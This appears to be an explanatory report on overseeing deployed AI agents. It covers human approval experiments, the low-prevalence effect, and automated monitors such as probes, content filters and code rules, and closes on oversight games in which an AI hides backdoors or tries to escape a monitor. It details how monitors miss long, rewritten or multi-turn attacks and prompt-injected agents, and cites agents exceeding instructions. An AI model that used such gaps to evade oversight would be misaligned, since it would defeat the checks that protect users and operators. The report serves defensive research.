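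Identical copies can affect the calculation because a pilot's work is usually not a random sample of the full service's future work. It usually comes from a few customers over a few weeks. If the model mishandles a kind of request that none of them makes, the fault will not appear in the pilot, but every copy in the full service will have it.

### Queues and common shocks

Suppose 20 human assistants serve 1,000 agents, each of which asks for help once an hour. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can handle 40 requests a minute and normally receive about 17. Then a single event that affects many agents adds 300 requests at once. Because ordinary requests keep arriving, the assistants can work through the backlog at only about 23 requests a minute, so clearing it takes about 13 minutes.

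The company grows to 10,000 agents but hires only enough people to have 100 assistants, five times as many as before.

| Illustrative figures | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Assistants | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary requests per minute | 17 | 167 |
| Answers possible per minute | 40 | 200 |
| Spare answers per minute | 23 | 33 |
| Extra requests in a common shock | 300 | 3,000 |
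| Time to clear them | 13 minutes | 90 minutes |

On an ordinary day, the smaller ratio of staff to agents looks efficient. If requests arrive at random, standard queueing formulas predict that only about one in 20 will have to wait, for an average of about two seconds. A manager who watched only the average waiting time would see no reason to hire more staff.

Larger teams can run with less slack because variations in the timing of independent requests partly cancel out. The typical variation in the number of requests per minute is about a quarter of the average with 1,000 agents, but only 8 percent with 10,000. The variations don't cancel out in a common shock, when all the agents send requests at the same time.

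Suppose the large service covers ten cities, each with 1,000 agents and its own 10 assistants. A shock of 300 requests in one city would take that city's team 90 minutes to clear. If all 100 assistants worked as one team, they could clear it in 9 minutes, because the other nine cities would have people to spare. But if the shock hit every city at once, the pooled team would face 3,000 requests and need 90 minutes, as long as ten separate teams would. Pooling therefore helps with local shocks but not with one that affects the whole fleet, such as a bad software update. The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco, covered below among the records of deployed agents, show how such a queue can affect a street.

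These figures assume that each answer still takes 30 seconds during the shock. If unfamiliar problems took a minute each, the small service would need 90 minutes instead of 13. The large service could answer only 100 requests a minute while 167 ordinary ones kept arriving, so its queue would grow until the problems became easier or agents stopped sending requests.

### Interactions between agents

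Testing a single robot can't reveal problems that arise only when two robots meet. For example, a warehouse robot that follows the rule "wait until the aisle is clear" may pass every test, but when two such robots meet in a narrow aisle, each waits for the other.

Each of n agents can meet n − 1 others. Multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Three robots form 3 pairs, 30 robots form 435, and 1,000 robots form 499,500. At one minute per pair, testing the 1,000 robots would take 8,325 hours, and it would miss some failures that occur only when three robots interact. Most pairs in a large fleet may never meet, so the formula gives an upper limit on the number of pairs to test. If each of the 1,000 robots shared aisles with only five others, there would be 2,500 pairs to test.

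Similar agents can also affect one another without direct contact. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which similar agents react together to the same information, pass errors through a network, and check each other poorly.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* limits the theory to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, and a process must finish within a certain time once started. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a minor fault became a crisis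 while the operators misunderstood what was happening. Backup devices can make matters worse because they add connections that people have to understand.

According to a US health agency's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (AHRQ PSNet), many health care organisations are complex by his definition, but only hospitals are tightly coupled. Groups of AI agents also differ in how tightly they are coupled. If one agent drafts a report that another will use next week, a person has days to find a mistake. If the second agent spends money within a second of receiving the first one's figures, a reviewer can only find a mistake after the money is spent.

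Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* traces their work on "high-reliability organisations" to the mid-1980s. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. Existing theory implied that such organisations would eventually fail, yet they had run dangerous operations for years with few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, several people watched the same operation, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing on a carrier.

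Their record is good evidence that complex, tightly coupled systems can sometimes be managed, but weaker evidence that a company could manage a fast-growing fleet of agents. The researchers chose organisations that were already doing well and had spent years learning how their systems behaved. Air traffic controllers also keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. A company could do the same by making agents wait before acting on one another's output, though this would slow them down somewhat.

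### What more staff or better monitors can offset

More staff can deal with the false alarms, but the 420 reviewers in the first example would never see the 100 harmful actions that the monitor missed. A monitor with the same catch rate but a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent would need only eight reviewers. Companies can also reduce false alarms by making an existing monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful actions. If its catch rate fell to 60 percent, seven reviewers could handle the alarms, but 400 harmful actions would get through each day.

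A second monitor could catch some of the harmful actions that the first one misses. If it also caught 90 percent of harmful actions and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, both would miss only 10 a day. The company would need nearly twice as many reviewers, about 830, because the second monitor would raise its own false alarms. If the second monitor missed exactly the same actions as the first, the company would still miss 100 harmful actions a day.

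Buying the second monitor from another company may not make its errors independent of the first monitor's. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two different models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although some of the models' training data may have included answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that how excessive such agreement appears depends on the baseline used, since some questions are hard for every model. A company choosing a second monitor can test for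 shared errors by running both monitors on the same harmful actions and counting how many both miss.

Neither remedy makes a short pilot more informative about rare harms. A better monitor may detect more of the harms that occur, but it can't detect one that didn't happen in 3,000 actions. The company needs a larger and more varied set of actions, which takes time to collect.

More staff would shorten the queue after a common shock. With 200 assistants, the large service would clear 3,000 extra requests in 13 minutes, but on an ordinary day its staff would be idle more than half the time. The service could instead keep 100 assistants and apply each answer to ten agents with the same problem. That would clear the backlog in about 9 minutes, but each wrong answer would misdirect ten agents.

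## Experiments on people who approve an agent's actions

Extra reviewers can shorten a queue, but they make an agent safer only if they stop the harmful actions they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people stop such actions. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command. Auto mode is a monitor that decides in the user's place, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it was at least as safe as an average user.

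Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that it was an evaluation but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones.

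| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the monitor's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the monitor allowed.

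The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Using the weights from the earlier coding-agent example, a refusal rate of 17 percent in short pilot sessions would fall to roughly 8 percent in sessions of 200 prompts (0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 5).

That forecast assumes the number of prompts caused the decline, which the experiment doesn't establish. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the position of the planted prompt. Even if the position was random, only sessions that ran past 50 prompts could count towards the later rate, and testers who clicked quickly may have reached that point more often. Some of the decline could therefore be a difference between careful and hasty testers.

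Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have read less carefully than developers protecting a real project. But developers who have clicked "approve" for months may be less careful than newcomers. The announcement also omits how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a tester who refused every command would have had a perfect catch rate.

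The monitor was compared with ordinary reviewers, not careful ones. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the monitor missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the monitor is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it also stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

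### Why people miss rare targets

The testers may have missed the dangerous command partly because nearly every other prompt was harmless. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

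People could miss more targets because they had become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they now needed more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two measures:

`d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)`

`c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2`

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 1.28. Sensitivity (d') is the ability to tell targets from harmless objects, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target. Suppose a reviewer at first catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. After a month of mostly harmless requests, the reviewer catches 70 percent and wrongly flags 2 percent. Sensitivity is about 2.6 both times, but the criterion has risen from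 0 to about 0.8. The reviewer can still recognise harm as well as before but approves actions more readily.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, or between medical images and simulated baggage. This is fairly good evidence that the effect carries over across kinds of image search. Its size is less certain, because reported shifts tended to be larger in small studies and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

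*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people received feedback after every image on whether they had been right. In one study of road hazards and another of blood cells, the shift appeared only with feedback. People who approve an agent's actions are rarely told whether each decision was right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. But a developer whose last hundred approvals caused no trouble may treat that as feedback.

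The experiments also used pictures, and reading a command is a different task. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people inspect fewer objects in baggage images when threats are rare. A reviewer might similarly stop reading a command halfway through. But Anthropic's experiment did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so it can't show how much rarity contributed.

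### Long sessions and trust in the machine

Another possible cause is vigilance decline, a fall in detection during a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An approval prompt also stays until it is answered, so a momentary lapse in attention should matter less.

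Habit and deadlines may matter more than tiredness. In interviews and a survey by Salerno and colleagues, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. These are self-reports, but they suggest that later prompts in a session may get less effort even from someone who isn't tired.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check it too little. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students a highly reliable but imperfect automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students were more likely to miss it than students who monitored the instruments without an aid.

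Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people would notice that an AI agent had been compromised. They gave 303 participants three tasks each from a set of nine, including hiring, medicine and software, and the agent was compromised in every task. In the medical task, for example, somebody had tampered with a patient questionnaire to skew the agent's diagnosis. Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6 percent later reported something unusual. The figure for the medical task was 7.3 percent, even though participants rated that task the most serious.

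When a coding agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals noticed, compared with 8.1 percent of other users. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that experts are worse at noticing. Unlike Skitka's experiment, Li and colleagues' study had no group that did the same tasks without an agent, so it could not isolate the effect of trusting one.

### Comparing fields

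In two other experiments, people decided whether to approve agents' actions in tasks other than coding. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in email, shared documents and purchasing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of errands and travel.

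| Experiment | Participants and tasks | How common harm was | Share stopped or noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers, coding | one planted command per session | 13.6% refused |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers, office tasks | 6 of 12 requests | 45% refused with an ordinary prompt |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action, everyday tasks | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% refused |
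| Li and colleagues | 303 people, nine kinds of task | every task | 8.6% noticed with only an opening warning |

In the three approval experiments, people caught the smallest share of harmful requests in coding, but such requests were also rarest there. The kind of harm differed too. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task, including a $12 insurance purchase. Participants who had to approve each action stopped only 12 percent of unrequested calls to the airport but 79 percent of public posts announcing that the user was travelling. That difference within one experiment is larger than the gap between Yan's average and Anthropic's, so a different choice of actions could have reversed the ranking of the fields.

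Li and colleagues' result shows that frequent harm is not enough either. All their participants faced an attack in every task, but most had no reason to expect one and no obvious sign of it. Approval prompts sometimes leave out information the reviewer needs. In one of Hossain's examples, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the report from invoice records the user had said not to share. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

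None of the four experiments tested bank employees approving loans or officials deciding on benefits. Only 24 of Li's 303 participants worked in health care, so even the medical result is weak evidence about clinicians. There is too little evidence to predict a hospital's catch rate from a software company's.

### Planted test cases

Airports already plant test cases using a system called Threat Image Projection, in which the scanner adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns immediately whether the threat was genuine, and managers send screeners with poor monthly results for more training. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether such cases also help people find real targets.

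In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 planted displays, with feedback, helped students find a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. A later experiment asked students to look for either a T or an O. When every planted display contained the same letter, students became no better at finding the other one. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter in most of the planted displays, which may explain this result.

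If the same holds for agents, planting file deletions in a reviewer's queue would not help the reviewer catch data leaks. People can't plant examples of a danger they haven't thought of, so the method would be weakest just after a move to a new sector. Evidence from other fields is mixed. The main result of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* is that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. That comparison doesn't rule out a benefit over a single reader. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in a baggage-screening task, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms.

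Planted cases can measure a catch rate even when they don't improve it, but frequent planting may distort the measurement. Becker and colleagues concluded that frequent planting raises the catch rate by making targets seem more common. The law firm that plants 50 harmful filings would therefore overestimate its catch rate, even if its reviewers never realised they were being tested. It could instead give each reviewer a single planted case, as Anthropic did, but it would then need many more reviewers.

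### Fewer decisions, better evidence and fresh reviewers

Showing participants fewer prompts did not lead them to stop a larger share of unrequested actions in Yan's experiment. One group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They then faced an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participant to review, seven of them unrequested. That group stopped 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions, no better than people who reviewed everything.

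Asking people to approve a whole plan is another way to give them fewer, larger decisions. In real use, people reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its individual commands. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more harm.

Giving reviewers better evidence looks more promising. Hossain's participants approved 55 percent of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 33 percent. A display that organised the same facts around the likely consequence reduced it to 24 percent, although this last improvement could be due to chance. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. They took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the organised display, twice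 as long as with the ordinary prompt. A reviewer at the national refund service has less than nine seconds for each proposal, which is too little time to use this display properly.

Alerts that interrupt people may help them notice trouble. In the study by Li and colleagues, 25 percent of participants who received such an alert about suspicious output noticed something wrong, compared with 8.6 percent of those who saw only the opening warning. But the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the gain is hard to assess. These alerts also require a monitor that can detect suspicious output in the new setting, a requirement the next section examines.

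Managers could also rotate reviewers or give each request to two people. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. None of the four agent experiments tested rotation, though it is a natural response to a decline over a session. A fresh reviewer should help if the previous one was tired, but if reviewers have learned that nearly everything is safe, their replacements will soon learn the same thing. Even early in a session, testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands.

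## Experiments on automated monitors in new domains and conditions

Automated monitors don't get tired during a long session, but they can fail when their inputs change. The auto mode blocked 89 percent of Anthropic's planted commands when checking a coding agent, the job its developers built it for. To predict how a monitor would handle medical records, or tasks a hundred times as long, we need to know how it makes its decisions.

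### How the main monitors work

A prompted language model receives a question, such as "Does this request seek help with a cyberattack?", followed by the input to check, and answers yes or no. An organisation can use it in a new domain by rewriting the question. However, checking every input with a second model as capable as the first can double the cost.

Developers train a classifier on examples labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting it until its answers match the labels, so they don't have to spell out what makes something harmful. But the classifier may come to rely on any pattern that separates the two groups, including an irrelevant one.

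A probe is a very small classifier that reads another model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). The model computes these numbers anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

Symbolic rules are ordinary program code. Before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, for example, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked, and refuse if it doesn't. The code gives the same answer every time, but it checks only the conditions the programmer wrote.

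### Probes on short and long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by placing a short request among whole code repositories. The harmless prompts among these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

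The simplest probe missed 13.7 percent of the short attacks and 99.1 percent of the long ones. It gives each token a score (s) and flags the prompt if the average over all n tokens is high enough:

`prompt score = (s1 + s2 + ... + sn) / n`

In an invented example, a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, every other token scores 0, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 1. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. If harmless code lengthens the prompt to 900,000 tokens, it dilutes the average to about 0.0002 and the probe doesn't flag the same request.

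The redesigned probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages as the prompt's score. In the example, a run of ten tokens inside the request scores 4 however long the prompt is. This design reduced the share of long attacks missed to 3 percent.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
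|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% |

Using the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because longer harmless text has more chances to look suspicious. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts. Even the redesigned probe raised more than twice as many false alarms on long prompts as simple averaging did, which affects how many staff are needed at high volume.

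Prompted language models can have trouble with length too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, missed 11 percent of short attacks and 55 percent of long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on short and long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe passes prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and the language model judges those in between. Sending the language model about 8 percent of prompts gave a lower error score than using either monitor alone. A combination costing about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt still did better than Flash. The error score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. The arrangement also depends on the probe giving intermediate scores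 to prompts it would otherwise misjudge. If a shift in the inputs gives attacks very low scores, the probe passes them without sending them to the language model.

The redesigned probe still missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten and 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such conversations. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The main tests all concerned cyberattacks, so they measured the effect of changing the form of the input, not of moving a monitor to another sector.

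### From harmful text to harmful actions

Companies have used content filters for years to block harmful requests and answers in chatbots. When the same filter is used on an agent, it has to judge actions. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three content filters on individual actions that agents were about to take. They used two sets of test cases named after older tests of agents, AgentHarm and AgentDojo. In AgentHarm, users ask for something harmful, such as a forged passport. In AgentDojo, the user's task is harmless, but the material the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to divert it.

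The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the catch rate with the share of alarms that are real. A score of 100 means the monitor made no mistakes, and 0 means it caught nothing.

| Monitor | Type | TS-Bench-Harm | TS-Bench-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | content filter | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | content filter | 82.3 | 26.1 |
| ProGuard | content filter | 82.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | general language model | 65.9 | 72.6 |
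| TS-Guard | built for agents | 76.4 | 83.5 |
| StepGuard | built for agents | 75.2 | 93.0 |

All three content filters did better than StepGuard on the first set but very badly on the second, probably because a diverted agent's actions often contain no harmful language. An email that forwards an invoice looks ordinary unless the monitor compares it with what the user asked for. A company that tested only with openly harmful requests could have chosen a filter that would miss nearly every diverted agent.

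Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe actions in the second set, but its accuracy there still works out to about 71 percent because most of the actions were safe.

A monitor built for agents won't necessarily work on every task involving them. Another monitor, AgentDoG, started from a general language model and received extra training in agent safety. Its average F1 rose from 63 to 78 when it judged complete records of an agent's work, but fell from 69 to 61 when it judged single actions. An organisation that used it for audits would therefore need to test it again before letting it block actions.

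Zheng and colleagues also ran StepGuard alongside a working agent in three test environments. In AgentDojo, 1.2 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 91 percent of its harmless tasks. In AgentDyn, another set of such attacks, 9.3 percent succeeded and the agent completed 67 percent of its harmless tasks. In AgentHarm, StepGuard reduced a score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 71 to 53 percent. The developers were testing their own monitor, so the poor result is easier to believe than the good ones.

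### Guardrails in six kinds of office work

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, compared agents in six domains using 580 scenarios. A scenario counted as a success only if the agent took the right actions and gave a correct answer. With no guardrails, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and the LlamaIndex software had these success scores:

| Domain | Score without guardrails |
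|---|---|
| Customer service | 83.0 |
| Finance | 78.5 |
| Email | 75.5 |
| Internal knowledge | 74.0 |
| Business intelligence | 72.5 |
| Calendar | 58.5 |

The agent therefore failed more than twice as often with calendars as in customer service. The same model's average score also fell as tasks got longer, from 82.3 on tasks with one step to 51.2 on tasks with seven. A guardrail that caught a constant share of errors would let more through in the harder domains and on the longer tasks, because the agent would make more errors there.

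The researchers then added three checks before each tool call, which looked for invalid details, missing steps and unnecessary calls, and sent corrections back to the agent. The checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes, but only 2 of 429 successes into failures. These figures combine all six domains, so they don't show whether the checks worked equally well in each.

The test also favours the checks, because the researchers designed them after seeing how agents failed in these scenarios. It doesn't measure how well the checks perform on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write the scenarios, graded the results and ran the checks, so its blind spots could affect all three. Most of the researchers worked for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms in the comparison.

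### Classifiers that meet unfamiliar data

Developers usually test a classifier on examples held back from training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows why this can overstate the classifier's performance. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including ordinary emails, harmful requests and attacks aimed at agents, and trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

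He measured performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When he left each dataset in turn out of the training and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4 percent to 8.8 percent.

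Results varied widely around the average. For the six datasets that came with their own test prompts, leaving a dataset out of training reduced accuracy on it by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. Tuning didn't help consistently. Reading the activations at a different token raised accuracy from 43 to 65 percent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but lowered it from 71 to 29 percent on a set of email attacks.

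One possible cause is that the probe learns to recognise the dataset. Several datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by learning, for example, that text formatted like an office email is safe. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time, so the probe could have used this shortcut. But the shortcut can't explain the whole gap. Removing the patterns that identified datasets did not close the gap, and it was still 12.5 points on a group of datasets that each contained both kinds of prompt.

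A company can run a similar test before moving a monitor to a new setting. If it has data from five departments, it can train the monitor on four and test it on the fifth. This will be a better guide to performance in a sixth department than testing on a random sample from all five, although it may still overestimate performance in a hospital or a bank.

In a follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to improve probes on unfamiliar data. They followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, then read the model's activations at the end of that instruction. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points with a Llama model, 3.2 with Gemma and 0.6 with Qwen, whose scores were already high. Asking for the labels "A" or "B" without defining them worked nearly as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the gain came mainly from the request to classify.

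The gains varied by dataset. With Llama, the AUC on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91 on a 100-point scale. But a different instruction, which only told the model to read carefully, reduced the AUC on another dataset from 83 to 63. Both authors work for Zenity, a security company, and they don't claim to have closed the gap that Fomin found. Their instruction is easy to try, but it needs testing in each new setting.

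### When training carries over

Monitors can also retain much of their skill on a new task. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained language models to recognise conversations in which a user sought help with cyberattacks. They then asked the models to judge from records of AI agents at work whether an agent had done anything dangerous. Training on the conversations improved the models' performance on this second task by 75 percent as much as training directly on agent records did.

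This is useful because a company entering a new domain usually has few examples from it. Adding cyberattack conversations to a small set of agent records kept improving performance even when the conversations outnumbered the records by 14 to 1. However, the benefit depended on the training task. Cyberattacks matched the agent records most closely and gave the most transfer.

Some monitors ignored new instructions after training. One model learned to detect harmful requests. When it was then asked "Is the user French?" about similar conversations, it kept answering yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before the training. Another model learned to detect cyberattacks but also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, even though its instructions mentioned only cyberattacks. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both problems but slightly reduced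 performance on the original task.

When an organisation rewrites a monitor's instructions for a new department, the monitor may continue to apply the old ones, and the organisation could easily miss this. Asking the monitor a few questions whose correct answers differ under the old and new instructions would expose the fault.

Zheng and colleagues also found evidence of transfer. They trained a version of StepGuard on two kinds of risk and tested it on six others. Its accuracy was 74.9 percent, compared with 76.8 percent after training on all eight kinds and 49.6 percent without the training. The training data was synthetic and used the same classification of risks as the test, so this was a smaller change than moving from an office to a hospital. The result still shows that training data doesn't have to include every kind of risk a monitor will be used to detect.

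### Writing rules for each domain

A symbolic rule behaves the same way on unfamiliar data, as long as the data contains what the rule checks. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that code could enforce 42 of 51 safety and security requirements for a customer service agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant. Most needed only a simple check before the agent used a tool.

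The lower share in medicine is suggestive, but language models wrote the medical requirements, and practising clinicians might have written different ones. The researchers also decided for themselves which requirements code could enforce.

They then compared enforcing requirements in code with stating them in the agent's prompt. With prompt instructions alone, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more, possibly because they could learn from a refusal what went wrong and try something else. A better model also helped, but less reliably. On the customer-service tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52 to 20 percent.

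Some requirements are hard to turn into code. A program can't easily check whether an agent has invented a fact, or whether an annoyed customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Requiring the customer to type the exact word "compensation" would make the compensation rule enforceable, but it would also reject requests made in other words. A learned monitor can judge such cases, but it may make mistakes nobody predicted.

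The bigger drawback of rules is that new ones have to be written when the agent moves to a new sector. The airline's check on who owns a ticket has no use in the hospital pharmacy, where someone who understands medicines has to write the rule on refrigerated stock. That rule would block the warm insulin every time, while a learned monitor given only what is on the pharmacist's screen could not detect the problem.

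Old rules can keep running after they stop being useful. Suppose a shop requires approval for refunds above $50, and a pharmacy copies the rule. If most returned medicines cost less than $50, most refunds will go through without review, and the code will report no error.

Rules are most practical when an agent has a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and found only five that gave checkable rules for everything the agent did, all of them for agents in a specific domain. Nobody can list every forbidden action for an assistant that may use any website or program, so such an assistant will need learned monitors as well as the rules its developers can write.

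### Overseeing a more capable system

The agent itself can become more capable while its monitor stays the same. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess:

`chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R − G) / 400))`

Here G is the overseer's rating in the game and R is the rating of the system it oversees. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50 percent chance of winning, and a 400-point disadvantage reduces it to about 9 percent. A 400-point gap in general ability does not necessarily produce a 400-point gap in a particular game. In the model, skill at a game stays flat until a player is able enough to understand it, then rises linearly with general ability, and finally levels off. The slope can differ between the overseer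 and the system it oversees.

The researchers used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player secretly working against them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for different answers and tries to choose the correct one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI system in a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

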